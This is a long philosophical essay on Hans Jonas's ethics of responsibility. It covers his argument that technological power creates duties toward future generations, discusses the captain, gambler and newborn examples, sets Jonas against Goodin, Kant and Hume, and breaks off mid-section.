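# Hans Jonas on why responsibility grows with power

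## Jonas and the problem of power over the unborn

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born philosopher best known for arguing that modern technology gives living people power over others who can neither repay nor resist them, above all people not yet born, and that this power itself creates duties. He came from a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach. He studied under Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann, and wrote his doctoral thesis on Gnosticism, a religious current of late antiquity that treated the world as a place where human beings do not belong. He left Germany in 1933 and served in the British Army's Jewish Brigade. After the war he went back to look for his mother and learned that the Nazis had murdered her at Auschwitz. From 1955 to 1976 he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He first made his name with his work on Gnosticism and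 became world-famous for the ethics he published in 1979 (Nielsen-Sikora, 2015, *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*).

Jonas turned to ethics late in his career. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, finds a first trace of it in a 1961 essay, where Jonas called human beings the mortal trustees of an immortal, divine cause. He didn't write on moral questions at any length until towards the end of the 1960s, and then often in response to particular issues, such as experiments on human subjects and the redefinition of death. In September 1972, in a lecture to a congress of learned societies in religion in Los Angeles, he set out the idea that ran through all these pieces, that technology had changed what human action is, so ethics had to change too. *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* followed in 1979, and an English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in 1984.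 According to Theis, the German book drew a strong response in a country that was becoming aware of ecological and nuclear danger, and the environmental movement made it a reference work but read it selectively. Hannah Arendt, a friend since their student days, told Jonas it was the book God had had in mind for him, though she can only have known drafts, since she died in 1975.

Judging by its table of contents, the first chapter of Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* covers the same topics as his Los Angeles lecture in nearly the same order. The book also repeats some of the lecture's wording. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes a phrase from page 21 about the "inherently 'utopian' drift" of modern action, which Jonas had already used in the lecture. The lecture is therefore the natural place to see how he first understood the problem.

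### What earlier ethics could take for granted

Jonas (1972) begins *Technology and Responsibility* by claiming that all previous moral thought, however much its teachings differed, shared three unstated premises. The first was that human nature and the nature of things fixed the human condition once and for all. The second was that, given this fixed condition, people could determine without much trouble what was good for human beings. The third was that human action, and therefore responsibility, had a short reach.

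Jonas's main example is a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. Man crosses the winter sea, ploughs the earth, snares birds, yokes horses and cures diseases. Jonas is struck by how little harm any of this does. Ploughing year after year does not exhaust the earth, and the sea does not run out of fish. Man's greatest work is the city, a small enclave within a nature that needs no human care. Right and wrong concerned what people did to one another inside the city, and dealing with everything outside it required only cleverness.

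The old commandments to love your neighbour, to treat others as you would wish them to treat you, and never to use a person merely as a means reflect the short reach of action. In each, the person who acts and the person affected are alive at the same time. Morality also required only modest knowledge. Kant thought that someone with no experience of the world, unable to foresee events, could still know what duty required. If a person meant well, thought the matter over and acted competently, nobody blamed him for what came of it much later.

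Jonas's claim about "all previous ethics" is very broad. A single old law protecting a forest for the grandchildren of the people who cut it would weaken the third premise. Jonas seems to have recognized this, since the book devotes a whole section to earlier "future-oriented" ethics, while the lecture dismisses the rivals in a sentence. But he needs only the weaker claim that earlier moralists did not have to ask whether humanity would continue to exist, because nothing anyone could do would decide it.

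### How the premises give way

Jonas argues that modern technology has extended the short reach of human action. Its effects spread across the planet and far into the future, they are very large in total, many of them are irreversible, and they are cumulative. The last feature matters most. Each use of a technology adds its effects to those of earlier uses, so each person acts in a different situation from those who acted earlier. Past experience stops being a guide because nobody has faced the new situation before. Taken far enough, the process can use up the conditions that made it possible.

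No single step needs to look dangerous. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, gives a more recent example than Jonas could. In 2009 the Stockholm Resilience Centre listed nine "planetary boundaries", including climate change, ocean acidification and biodiversity loss, which the everyday use of technology, even without weapons, might push the Earth across. Tiarsmith leaves it to the empirical sciences to determine whether these boundaries really are tipping points, and holds that the mere possibility is enough to raise the moral question. That seems right, but the numbers matter in deciding how much anyone would have to give up.

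The human condition is no longer fixed, for two reasons. Nature has turned out to be vulnerable, so the stable background of human life is no longer guaranteed, and technology has begun to alter human beings themselves. Jonas discusses three examples of such technology, all fairly speculative in 1972. The first is the slowing of ageing. If people live much longer, fewer can be born. In the extreme case, where nobody dies, nobody can be born and the world has no young people. The living would be deciding how many others could exist. The second is the control of behaviour, for instance by giving schoolchildren drugs that make them willing to learn. The third is genetic design, where he asks who would choose what future human beings should be like, by what standards, and with what right to experiment on people who do not exist yet. Jonas argues that no older moral principle was made for such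 choices, though he insists that he is not predicting any of these developments.

The second premise depended on the first, because people could infer the human good from a condition that never changed. Once they can choose to change that condition, they have less to infer the good from. For example, nobody needed a view on how long a human life should last when nobody could change the upper limit.

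Our limited foresight makes the problem worse. Jonas thinks our ability to predict necessarily lags behind our ability to act, because the same growth in technical knowledge that extends the effects of our actions also makes them harder to foresee. He concludes that we have a duty to find out as much as possible about remote consequences and a duty to treat our remaining ignorance as a reason for restraint.

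The short reach is the best supported of the three failures, because a reader can doubt every forecast about longevity or genetic design and still accept that industrial societies do things that will mainly affect people born long afterwards.

### Duties that nobody can return

The unborn raise a difficulty that distance alone would not. Most familiar morality is reciprocal, in that one person's duty mirrors another's claim. Anna has a claim that Ben not rob her, so Ben has a duty not to. Since they stand in the same position, Ben has the same claim on Anna, and she has the same duty to him. Reciprocity also gives each of them a reason to comply, because each can help the other and make trouble if the other cheats.

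Tiarsmith quotes a brutal version of the idea from Thucydides. Athenian envoys tell the leaders of Melos, a small island they are about to crush, that questions of right arise only between equals in power. Few philosophers would put it like that, but the envoys had noticed that arrangements based on mutual advantage give little protection to someone who has nothing to offer and cannot hit back.

People not yet born are in this position. They can neither help nor harm the living, but the living can spoil the world they will inhabit or prevent them from being born at all. Other inequalities of power can in principle reverse, as when a subject people revolts or a poor country grows rich, but no generation can ever gain power over its ancestors.

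Reciprocity changes its pattern when we extend it across generations and say that we owe later ones as much as earlier ones gave us. The sentiment is decent, but our benefactors are dead and our beneficiaries had no part in the bargain, so nobody is in a position to hold us to it.

The same problem arises in the sophisticated theory of John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls treated society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage and asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in it. In Tiarsmith's reconstruction of the argument, the choosers all belong to the same generation but do not know which one. Their predecessors have already saved or failed to save, so agreeing to save for their successors can only leave the choosers with less, and if they are self-interested, they would refuse. Rawls saw the problem and returned to it several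 times.

Jonas allows that future people will have some claims against us. *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (Harper's, 2007) translates a passage from his 1979 book in which he separates two complaints they could make. They will exist in any case, and they never asked to. If our carelessness has ruined the world for them, or damaged the human constitution itself, they will have a right to accuse us, however remote from them we are. But they can hold only their own parents to account for the fact that they exist.

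This covers the conditions of future lives, but not the case where there are none, since people who never exist cannot accuse anyone. Jonas accepts, in a line that Theis quotes, that what does not exist has no claim to exist. If every duty had to correspond to a claim, a generation could let humanity die out by having no children, and it would have wronged none of its possible successors. Jonas thinks it would still have failed in a duty. He therefore needs duties that correspond to no claim, and he looks for their model in the care that parents owe a newborn.

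### The new imperative

In the lecture Jonas puts the duty to the future in four ways, and he repeats them in the book:

1. Act so that the effects of what you do are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".
2. Act so that those effects do not destroy the future possibility of such life.
3. "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
4. When you choose now, include "the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will".

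The German text of 1979, which the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)* reproduces in extracts, adds "on earth" to the first formulation and uses "integrity" instead of "wholeness" in the fourth. Neither change alters the meaning much. Theis changes it more by leaving out "human" when quoting the first formulation, which makes it about the permanence of genuine life on earth. That is an easy slip to make with a book that environmentalists took up, but the imperative is about human life. Jonas asks separately whether the rest of nature has a claim on us for its own sake.

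Jonas offers the four formulations as versions of one command, but they are not quite equivalent. The third is about humanity continuing, the first about *genuine* human life continuing, and the fourth about human beings remaining whole. A society that used drugs to keep its members alive, content and docile indefinitely could satisfy the third but would fail the first and fourth. Jonas clearly wants the stronger reading, since he describes the goal as a world inhabited by a mankind "worthy of the human name". He therefore has to say what counts as genuine and who gets to decide.

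### Kant's test and Jonas's

Jonas models his imperative on Kant's to show how the two differ. Kant's categorical imperative tests the maxim of an action, which is the rule the person is acting on, by asking whether that person could will it as a universal law. The standard example is a false promise. If everybody borrowed money on promises they did not mean to keep, nobody would believe such promises, so the rule would defeat itself. It does not matter whether one lie would actually lead others to lie, because the universal law exists only in the thought experiment.

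Jonas asks whether human life can continue with the real effects of an action. Unlike Kant, he does not need to imagine everyone acting the same way, because the actions he has in mind are already collective and their effects do reach everyone. His test also takes account of time, which Kant's check of a maxim's consistency does not, because it follows those effects into an actual future with no fixed end.

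Suppose a generation adopts the rule of using up whatever it likes and leaving nothing behind. Every member can follow this rule and get what he expects from it. The series of generations ends sooner, but the rule does not defeat itself as the false promise does in Kant's example. On Jonas's reading, then, the rule passes Kant's test, though it plainly fails Jonas's own.

Jonas admits that a person can break his imperative without contradiction. Someone can consistently will to sacrifice the future for the good of the present, or to sacrifice the living for their descendants. Jonas holds that the succession of human generations ought to continue, even if it should contain more misery than happiness. He believes this commandment is prior to the whole succession and that only metaphysics can ground it.

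A Kantian may well find this reading of Kant incomplete. Kant also asked what a rational agent could *will*. He thought that some rules, such as never helping anyone, could hold universally without contradiction and still be impossible to will, because everybody needs help at some point. This argument does not obviously extend to future people, since a contented last generation might need nothing from successors.

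Tiarsmith, who thinks Jonas's own proof fails, argues for the same duty in a different way. On this argument, nobody can hold a moral principle to be supreme and not care whether anyone remains for it to bind, so every binding principle brings with it a duty to preserve its own preconditions. The argument has some force, but it needs a further premise. "Keep your promises" could bind everyone who ever makes a promise, and everyone could obey it perfectly, even if promising one day ended. A duty to keep promisers in existence follows only if we add that it is good for there to be moral agents at all, which is the sort of premise Jonas called metaphysical. Jonas therefore seems right that consistency alone does not establish the duty, and right to be uneasy about it. In the 1979 book, as Theis reports, he conceded that a duty towards what does not yet exist is hard to justify in theory, and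 perhaps impossible without religion.

### A command addressed to governments

All four formulations address a single "you", but Jonas says they are meant for public policy rather than private conduct. Kant could address the individual because effects played no part in his test. Jonas does test effects, so his command has to go to whoever produces them on the relevant scale, which no household does. He says the aggregate is what counts. This is plausible, but the aggregate consists of what many people do, and Jonas does not explain in the lecture how the duty divides among them.

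Another problem is that elected governments answer to interests that exist now. In practice, rights come to be respected because the people who have them complain, and future people cannot yet do so. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," Jonas told his audience, and by the time they can complain, the culprits will be gone. Tiarsmith notes that several countries have since written protections for future generations into their constitutions. These probably help, but they work only if living people invoke them and living judges enforce them. The unborn would therefore have a representative whom present people appoint and can ignore.

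Jonas asked what force could represent the future in the present, but said we must first ask what insight or knowledge of value should guide that force. He admitted that he was stuck on this first question. In his view, the science that had produced the new powers had also removed the basis for norms by treating first nature and then man as value-neutral. He wondered whether any ethics could restrain such powers without the category of the sacred. But people can't make themselves have religious faith because it would be useful, so ethics would have to rely on reason.

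The University of Vienna extracts show that he kept this admission almost word for word in the book, under the heading of an ethical vacuum. It closes the first chapter, and the five chapters that follow include a theory of responsibility. The starting point of that theory is already in the lecture, where Jonas remarked in passing that the whole biosphere has become something we must answer for "because of our power over it".

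## How power creates and enlarges responsibility

In 1972, Jonas told his audience that we must answer for the biosphere "because of our power over it". This was an unusual use of "answer for", since people normally answer for what they have already done, and most of what worried Jonas had not happened yet. In *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish translation of his 1979 book, Jonas (1995) deals with this difficulty by distinguishing two senses of "responsibility".

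### Answering for a deed and looking after a good

In the formal sense, responsibility means being answerable afterwards for what one has done. The person must have caused something, and the connection must be close enough for others to trace it back to him, but he need not have been at fault. Jonas uses the old rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a kingdom. The workman who forgot the nail is not responsible for the lost battle, because nobody could have foreseen that consequence. The rider can still claim damages from the owner of the forge, who has to pay for his workman's carelessness even if he did nothing wrong himself.

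Criminal liability depends more on the act than on its results. A court can punish conspirators even if the police discovered their plot before anyone was harmed. Liability still requires some power, since courts do not try people for imagining atrocities they have no means of committing.

Formal responsibility applies to every action but gives nobody a goal. Jonas observes that the less a person does, the less he has to answer for, so unless he has some positive duty, it may be prudent to do nothing.

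In the substantive sense, a person is responsible *for* something outside himself, whose good he has to look after in advance. For Jonas, the object must be a living thing whose future is not assured, and it must have a claim to exist or to do well. It must also depend on the person's power or be threatened by it. The duty follows from the object's claim. Jonas thinks the feeling of responsibility is what gets people to act, but he says explicitly that someone can have a responsibility without feeling it.

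In a note to *The Concept of Responsibility*, an English essay from the same project, Jonas (1981) explains why one word serves for both senses. Whoever has the job of looking after something will later have to answer for what he did or failed to do about it. This matters most when someone fails to act. If a babysitter reads a magazine while the child wanders into the road, she is accountable for doing nothing because the child was already in her care.

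### The gambler and the captain

We are formally responsible even for our most irresponsible acts, so "irresponsible" must refer to a lack of something other than formal responsibility. Jonas looks for it in the example of a gambler. A man who stakes his fortune at a casino is reckless. If the fortune belongs to someone else, he is a criminal. If he has a family, he acts irresponsibly whether he wins or loses, even though the money is his own.

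A gambler with no dependants and a family man may place the same bet, each with his own money. The only difference is that other people's welfare depends on the family man's money. He is irresponsible even if he wins, so the judgement can't be about damage. In the same way, a reckless driver who is alone in his car is merely careless with his own safety, but with passengers on board he is irresponsible, even if everyone gets home safely. By letting them in, he took charge of their safety for the journey.

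In Jonas's third case, a ship's captain has a millionaire among his passengers who is the main shareholder in the shipping line and can hire or fire him. The millionaire is much the more powerful of the two overall, but the captain commands the ship, so he is responsible for everyone on it, including the millionaire. If the millionaire wants a speed record and the captain gives in against his better judgement, the captain acts irresponsibly. Jonas notes that the millionaire can nevertheless reward the captain for giving in and punish him for responsibly refusing.

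The case suggests that responsibility comes from power over a particular good, not from wealth or rank in general. But if the millionaire threatens to sack the captain for not speeding up, the millionaire is using his general power to affect the passengers' safety. On Jonas's own account, he then becomes responsible for it too, while the captain remains as responsible as before.

The captain's contract explains how he came to have power over the people aboard, but it doesn't fully explain why he has to use that power for their good. Jonas does recognise duties that come from an agreement. A tax collector who agreed to collect taxes must collect them whatever he thinks of the tax system, and his duty lasts only as long as the job. The captain's duty doesn't depend on an agreement in this way, because he may not let a stowaway drown, even one who has no ticket and no agreement with anybody.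 Similarly, if the captain collapses and one passenger knows how to steer, she ought to take the wheel although nobody appointed her.

### Reversing Kant

Later in the same chapter, Jonas reverses Kant's formula "you can, because you ought". *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit* (Moser, 2016) quotes the passage. In Kant's best-known illustration, a prince orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against someone innocent. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he knows that he could, because he knows that he ought to. He thus learns from his duty that he is free.

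Jonas replies that today we have to say "you ought, because you do, because you can". He adds that our enormous capacity is already at work. The content of the duty comes from what this power does, and the duty is essentially a response to what is already happening.

Jonas's slogan is a good one, but it doesn't really contradict Kant. Kant's "can" refers to a person's ability to do right when he would rather not, while Jonas's refers to the ability to change things in the world. Kant was also explaining how we know that we are free, and Jonas is explaining where some of our duties come from. A reader could accept both claims and still believe that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

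A more serious worry is that ability alone doesn't seem to create duties. A pianist who could teach her neighbour's children to play has no duty to do so. If "can" were enough for "ought", everyone would have a duty to do everything they could. The middle term of Jonas's formula, "because you do", answers part of this worry. Industrial societies are already affecting the climate, so they have something to take charge of.

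Jonas also includes power that is not yet in use. He writes that a good of the first order becomes our responsibility when it comes within reach of our power, and "especially" when it comes within reach of what we are doing anyway. The word "especially" implies that people who have so far done nothing can be responsible too. If a man walks past a pond where a child is drowning and no one else is there, most people would agree with Jonas that he has to help, even though he had no part in the child's trouble. The piano lessons don't qualify because nothing of the first order depends on them. So power creates a duty only when something important depends on it, and "power creates duties" is shorthand for that.

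The anonymous blogger vulpesvale, in *The Unspeakable and Beyond*, accepts Jonas's account of what technology has done to responsibility but objects that objective value, even if it exists, does not assign an obligation to any particular agent. The objection is right about value taken by itself, since the fact that a drowning child's life matters does not settle who should go into the pond. For Jonas, the obligation falls on whoever has the power to help. This identifies the rescuer very well when one person is at the pond but badly when twenty are, because each can point to the other nineteen. Jonas uses the example of the newborn to answer the sceptic who doubts that any fact, including a fact about dependence, could amount to a demand.

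### What grows when power grows

Moser sums up Jonas's view by saying that the more power a person has, the more responsibility they have. This could mean that power makes a duty possible, since nobody owes what they cannot do. It could also mean that power creates the duty, so that a person who gains power over others owes them something they didn't owe before. Or it could mean that more power enlarges an existing duty, by extending it to more people or making it stricter.

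Hardly anyone would dispute that power makes duties possible, but this does not support the idea that the powerful owe more, since they may have no duties to begin with. Jonas's distinctive claim, subject to the qualification about dependence, is that power gives rise to duties. He says that even a usurper who wanted only power acquires responsibility along with it. Whether more power enlarges the duty is harder to judge, because "more power" can mean several different things.

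Suppose the captain can save a few hours by passing close to a reef, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the ship and all its passengers. Each passenger runs the same risk however many are on board, but the expected loss is 0.0001 lives with one passenger, 0.03 with 300, and 800,000 with 8 billion.

With 300 passengers instead of one, the captain clearly owes safety to more people, but he doesn't seem to owe more to each. A lone passenger would have good reason to complain if he took the reef route because she was the only one aboard. Yet he may have to do more in total for the 300, even though no individual passenger has a stronger claim. Safety equipment that costs 30,000 pounds may be too much to ask for one traveller, but for 300 it comes to 100 pounds each.

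A captain's duty to each passenger depends more on how completely that passenger relies on him than on how many are aboard. Passengers on a harbour ferry could swim ashore, and other boats would pick them up, but in the middle of the ocean they have only the captain. One passenger there may have a stronger claim on him than any of 300 in the harbour. The length of the voyage matters too. Jonas remarks that a captain doesn't ask his passengers what they did before the voyage or what they will do after it. If the voyage lasted their whole lives, he would also have to think about their schooling and old age, and his task would start to resemble a parent's.

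With 8 billion passengers, everybody alive is on the ship. Nobody remains on shore to send a rescue party or hold an inquiry, and if the ship goes down there will be no more human beings. In addition to what he owes each passenger, the captain now has a different kind of duty, which is to consider whether humanity will continue. He has this duty because everyone is on board, not because there are so many passengers. He would also have it if he were carrying the last 300 people on earth, but not if another 8 billion had stayed at home.

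Jonas's imperative applies when humanity as a whole is at stake, and it gives little guidance in ordinary cases. Wolff (2010), in *Responsibility in an Era of Modern Technology and Nihilism. Part 2*, illustrates this with a dilemma that Jonas discusses, in which a house is burning and one can save either a child or Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. Jonas finds it obvious that one should save the child. Wolff points out that this answer doesn't come from the imperative, which concerns humanity collectively, and concludes that the imperative needs other kinds of ethics alongside it. Wolff seems to be right. Humanity will survive the loss of either one, so the child's claim must have some other basis.

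A captain with everyone on board would therefore have two kinds of duties, which could conflict. He might be able to save the ship only by throwing some passengers overboard, and knowing that his responsibility has grown with his power wouldn't tell him whether he may do this.

### Starting from dependence

The political theorist Robert Goodin reached similar conclusions in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), but he started from vulnerability rather than power. He asked why we owe special care to our children, friends, patients and clients, and rejected the usual answer that we took these duties on voluntarily. He argued that if one person's interests are vulnerable to another's actions and choices, the other has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and that its strength depends on how much he can affect them. People are always vulnerable to someone in particular and in some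 particular respect, as the passengers are vulnerable to the captain's navigation much more than to his opinions.

The two theories overlap a lot because power over someone and vulnerability to someone are the same relation seen from opposite sides. Jonas often looks at it from the weaker side. In a passage that Moser places at the head of her article, he describes responsibility as care for another being that we recognise as a duty, and asks what will happen to that being if we do not look after it. Goodin's version has the advantage that he states explicitly what the duty varies with, and the captain cases mostly support him. A passenger in mid-ocean has the stronger claim because more of what happens to her depends on the captain.

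Goodin and Jonas differ over people who depend on each other equally. Two climbers on one rope depend on each other for their lives, so by Goodin's principle each is responsible for the other. Jonas doubts that responsibility in the strict sense exists between complete equals. He even sees some merit in Cain's question about whether he is his brother's keeper, since God accuses Cain of murder and not of irresponsibility. In Jonas's view the climbers show solidarity, and they are responsible for the success of the climb. That seems forced, because if one of them slips and hangs from the rope, his partner is plainly responsible for *him*, whatever happens to the climb. Jonas could agree, because he allows that responsibility arises between siblings when one of them falls into need. But then the inequality he requires can come and go within a minute, and it separates responsibility from solidarity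 less sharply than he suggests.

The Hungarian philosopher Agnes Heller criticised Jonas's theory as abstract and asymmetric. Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo reply that she gives too little weight to what present-day technology has changed. Their reply holds for people not yet born, who will never be in a position to take responsibility for us, but it doesn't show that responsibility in general has to be one-sided.

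Goodin's principle, too, can imply duties that people don't have. A rejected suitor may be so much in love that his happiness depends entirely on whether one woman will marry him, but she has no duty to do so. Jonas can partly avoid this problem because he ties the strongest responsibilities to goods of the first order. Like claims, Goodin's principle can support a duty not to ruin the world for later people, but not a duty to ensure that there are any, because people who never exist have no interests that could be vulnerable.

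### The duty to know

Ignorance often counts as an excuse when people assign blame after the event. Moser recalls Hegel's view that only what lay in a person's purpose can be imputed to him, and Jonas's workman escapes blame for the lost kingdom because nobody could have foreseen it. Yet Moser observes that Jonas places his own concept of responsibility at exactly the point where the consequences of an action can no longer be foreseen. If my task is to look after something, then finding out what could harm it is part of the task. A captain who hits a charted rock can't excuse himself by saying that he never looked at the chart. The duty to find out about remote effects, which Jonas had already stated in his lecture, therefore becomes the "first duty" of the ethics in his book.

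This duty grows with power. Someone in a rowing boat can stop within a few metres, so they need to see only a little further than that. Suppose a tanker takes three kilometres to stop and the lookout can see only one. By the time he sees a rock, it is too late to stop, so the captain must either find a way to see further or slow down.

Jonas believes that modern societies are in the tanker's position. In another note to his 1981 essay, he returns to a point from his 1972 lecture, that foresight lags behind action. In that lecture he also called for a new kind of humility. Older forms of humility came from a sense of how little human beings could do, whereas the new kind would come from seeing that our power to act exceeds our power to foresee. Research can narrow this gap, but Jonas doesn't expect it to close, so the remaining option is to slow down. He has separate rules for deciding how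 far to slow down when the forecasts are uncertain.

A duty to know could become impossible to fulfil, because everything we do has effects that continue indefinitely. The French philosopher Paul Ricœur, whom Moser cites, thought it senseless either to ignore the consequences of an action or to assume unlimited responsibility for them, since nobody could then do anything. Robert Spaemann, a German philosopher in the Catholic tradition, set narrower limits. He used Thomas Aquinas's example of a judge who must condemn a criminal for the common good, while the criminal's wife properly wants to save him for the sake of the family. Each has a limited area to look after, and God looks after the whole. Spaemann thought that people who take responsibility for everything overburden themselves and put themselves in God's place.

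Moser answers on Jonas's behalf that Jonas didn't want human beings in that place, but if we can no longer count on God or history to make things turn out well, nobody else is left to look after the whole. This is a fair reply about human beings taken together, but it is less convincing about any one person, because the fact that nobody else is in charge doesn't put that person in charge.

### Giving power up

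A person can sometimes escape the duties that come with power by giving up the power. A captain may resign in port, and Jonas accepts that people can withdraw from responsibilities they took on by agreement, just as the other side can release them. He also says that nobody has a formal duty to seek public office, so a person can decline some kinds of power before having them.

A captain can't resign in the middle of a storm by leaving in a lifeboat, because leaving is itself a use of his power over the passengers, and probably the worst one available. A sensible rule seems to be that he may hand over his power if the people who depend on it will be at least as safe afterwards. Jonas doesn't state this rule, but it fits his distinction between being liable to blame for what one has done and being charged with looking after others. People who worry only about blame have a reason to do as little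 as possible, even though those in their care can be harmed by inaction. Jonas thinks this failure is more dangerous than the gambler's because no one can point to a particular act.

The effects of technology can outlast the power that produced them. A country can shut down its nuclear reactors, but it still has to guard the waste, which will remain dangerous for many thousands of years. In other cases, the most responsible thing to do with a power may be to give it up completely, if people can.

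### Power over power

Jonas doubts that modern societies can restrain their technological power. In the fifth chapter of the book, he describes how people first gain power over nature and then become compelled to use it. A country that feeds a large population with artificial fertiliser, for instance, can't suddenly stop using it without causing a famine, and a firm that turns down a cheaper process loses customers to one that adopts it. Jonas says societies lack "power over power", by which he means the ability to restrain a technological power that has begun to drive its own growth.

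What looks like technology driving itself consists largely of the pressure that the people who build and buy it put on one another. Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo point out that Jonas regarded this self-propulsion as a historical phenomenon, not as part of the human condition. So it could in principle end. To end it, a society would have to change the pressures, because the firm with the more expensive process can't do much by restraining itself.

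In a line Moser quotes, Jonas says that duty arises in human beings as the self-control of a power that works consciously. A captain who eases back the throttle is clearly controlling himself, but with a whole society it is much less clear who is supposed to control what. Moser asks whether we are as powerful as Jonas suggests, given that many people feel more and more helpless. According to her, Jonas knew about this problem. An individual's power may be small, and may even be shrinking, while humanity's power increases enormously. Since everyone contributes to the increase, all of us are responsible, although no individual need be.

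That may be true, but nobody could act on it. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, identifies a gap in Jonas's thought that helps to explain why. Jonas writes about humanity's relation to nature without a developed account of society, through which human beings deal with nature. He has the beginnings of an answer for organised groups. The owner of the forge was responsible for his workman because, as Jonas puts it, a superior gathers the causal power of his subordinates in himself. The same reasoning can apply to a company or a government, but not to humanity as a whole, which has no such superior.

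Goodin's book is more helpful here. He held that when someone's interests are vulnerable to a group of people, the group has a responsibility to organise a scheme to protect them and to carry it out. Imagine a ship with no captain and limited fuel, where each of the 300 passengers runs a small heater. Together the heaters will use enough fuel to leave the ship stranded, though no single one would. No passenger yet has a duty to keep to a fixed ration, because nobody has set one. But each can call for a meeting, vote for a ration and keep to it afterwards. A passenger the others listen to can do more to bring this about than one they ignore, so it is reasonable to expect more of her. A duty that belongs to the whole group can therefore still vary with each member's power.

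Applied to Jonas, this would mean that the duty to create power over power falls mainly on those who can help create it. Jonas doesn't say whether a passenger should turn off her own heater if the meeting fails and everybody else keeps theirs on. If the meeting succeeds, someone will have to enforce the ration. That person will have a power over the other passengers that nobody on the ship had before and, by Jonas's reasoning, will be responsible for them too.

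## The newborn as the model of a one-way duty

Unlike passengers who appoint someone to enforce a ration, a newborn baby can neither choose nor dismiss the adults who look after it, and it has nothing to offer them. Near the end of the fourth chapter of his book, Jonas makes this case the archetype of responsibility, the original case from which we understand the others. In an earlier passage, quoted in the review in the Claremont Review of Books, he calls it a "one-way relationship to dependent progeny" that comes with the biological facts of procreation.

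Jonas uses the newborn to argue that some duties run in only one direction. He also uses it to argue that a plain fact can contain a duty, which many modern philosophers think impossible. The example supports the first claim much better than the second.

### The argument in steps

Jonas doesn't number his premises, but his argument seems to be this:

1. A newborn exists, and it already strives to go on living.
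2. It cannot keep itself alive.
3. Somebody has the power to keep it alive or let it die.
4. When a living being is in someone's power in this way, its mere existence demands that person's care.
5. Therefore that person ought to look after the newborn.

Nobody disputes the baby's existence, its helplessness or the adult's power, so the argument depends on step 4. Jonas writes, in a passage quoted in Farrell's *Deriving “Ought” from “Is”* (2010), that the newborn combines the force of "being already there" with the "demanding impotence of being-not-yet". That is, the baby is already somebody but can't yet keep itself alive, so other people have to do it. A merely possible child has no life to preserve, and a healthy adult can mostly look after himself. The baby's need is enough to create the duty. As Moser explains, the adult doesn't first have to judge whether the baby deserves care, and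 no contract is involved.

Jonas uses the word "demand" to mean that anyone who sees what the baby is and what condition it is in also sees that somebody ought to look after it. He doesn't mean a request, because a newborn can't ask yet, and even a touching request wouldn't oblige anybody. He also doesn't mean the pity or love that adults may feel.

Jonas also says that without natural responsibility of this kind, there could be no responsibility "by contract". This is hard to believe as a claim about all contracts, because a roofer who has promised to mend a roof has to mend it even if nobody has a natural duty to a newborn. The claim is more plausible for care. A nanny can take charge of a child for the afternoon because the child already needs somebody to be in charge, and her contract only settles who that will be.

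### What "look and you know" is meant to prove

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Later philosophers turned his remark into a rule that no duty follows from facts alone. For example, you can't conclude that you ought to feed a baby just from the facts that it will die if nobody feeds it and that you have milk. You also need the premise that people ought to keep babies alive when they can, which is not a statement of fact.

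Jonas considers it a dogma that an "is" can never coincide with an "ought." One exception is enough to refute it, and he offers the newborn. He writes that the baby's mere breathing addresses an "ought" to the people around it, to take care of it: "Look and you know." Moser points out that Jonas calls this demand impossible to contradict, not impossible to resist. People can ignore it, just as they can ignore a valid proof.

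Jonas also has a more general reply, which *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs. He argues that the strict separation of fact and value assumes that whatever exists has no value in itself. This is a metaphysical assumption from a picture of the world that took shape in the modern era, so he feels free to propose a different metaphysics. He grants that a physicist who describes the baby as cells and molecules will find no duty among them. But the physicist won't find the baby's hunger there either, so the absence of duty from the description doesn't show that there is no duty.

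This reply achieves less than Jonas wants. It shows that someone can believe living things have value without contradicting any science, but not that the belief is true. It also doesn't refute Hume's rule that no duty follows from purely factual premises. If being a baby already includes having a claim to care, then "this is a baby" isn't a purely factual premise, because it already contains the duty. Jonas might accept this, since he thinks there is no "mere" fact in the newborn's case. But then he is reporting what he sees, and a sceptic who denies seeing it has made no mistake in logic.

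Usami (宇佐美, 1995), in *責任倫理と討議倫理*, a comparison of Jonas with his critic Karl-Otto Apel, locates the gap more exactly. If a being has purposes and so affirms its own existence, this may show that it should exist from its own point of view, but not that anyone else should keep it in existence. A tapeworm, for example, strives to go on living and can't survive outside its host, who can kill it with a pill. Everything claimed about the baby in the first three steps of the argument is also true of the tapeworm, but hardly anyone thinks the host owes it anything. A baby's life presumably matters far more than a tapeworm's, but that is a judgement of value, and the sceptic wanted to know where such judgements come from. Looking at the baby doesn't answer that question, though Jonas hopes his general theory of value will.

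Some people may feel no responsibility when they look at a newborn, and *Responsibility to Others in the Future* argues that a single such person would deprive Jonas's theory of universal validity. That seems too quick, because Jonas holds that people can have responsibilities they don't feel, just as red and green lights differ in colour even if a colour-blind driver can't see the difference. The driver, however, can check the colours with an instrument. Someone who feels no responsibility for a baby can find out that other people do, but has no instrument for checking whether they are right.

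The newborn is therefore an example of a duty that nearly everybody already accepts, not a proof for somebody who doubts all duties. The example still counts against the view that we owe things only to those who can repay us or make trouble for us. Anyone who holds that view has to say that parents who let an unwanted baby starve have done it no wrong, and most people would sooner give up the view than say that.

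### Whose baby is it?

Jonas gives more than one answer to the question of who ought to look after the baby, and why. He writes that the parents made an implicit pledge when they conceived the child, which suggests that they owe it care because they caused it to exist. In the same passage, he adds that the duty may be carried out "even by others". *Responsibility to Others in the Future* quotes a 1992 book in which he says that a vulnerable being has a claim on me once I have power over it. I may come to have that power by accident, but the claim binds me more if I chose to have it.

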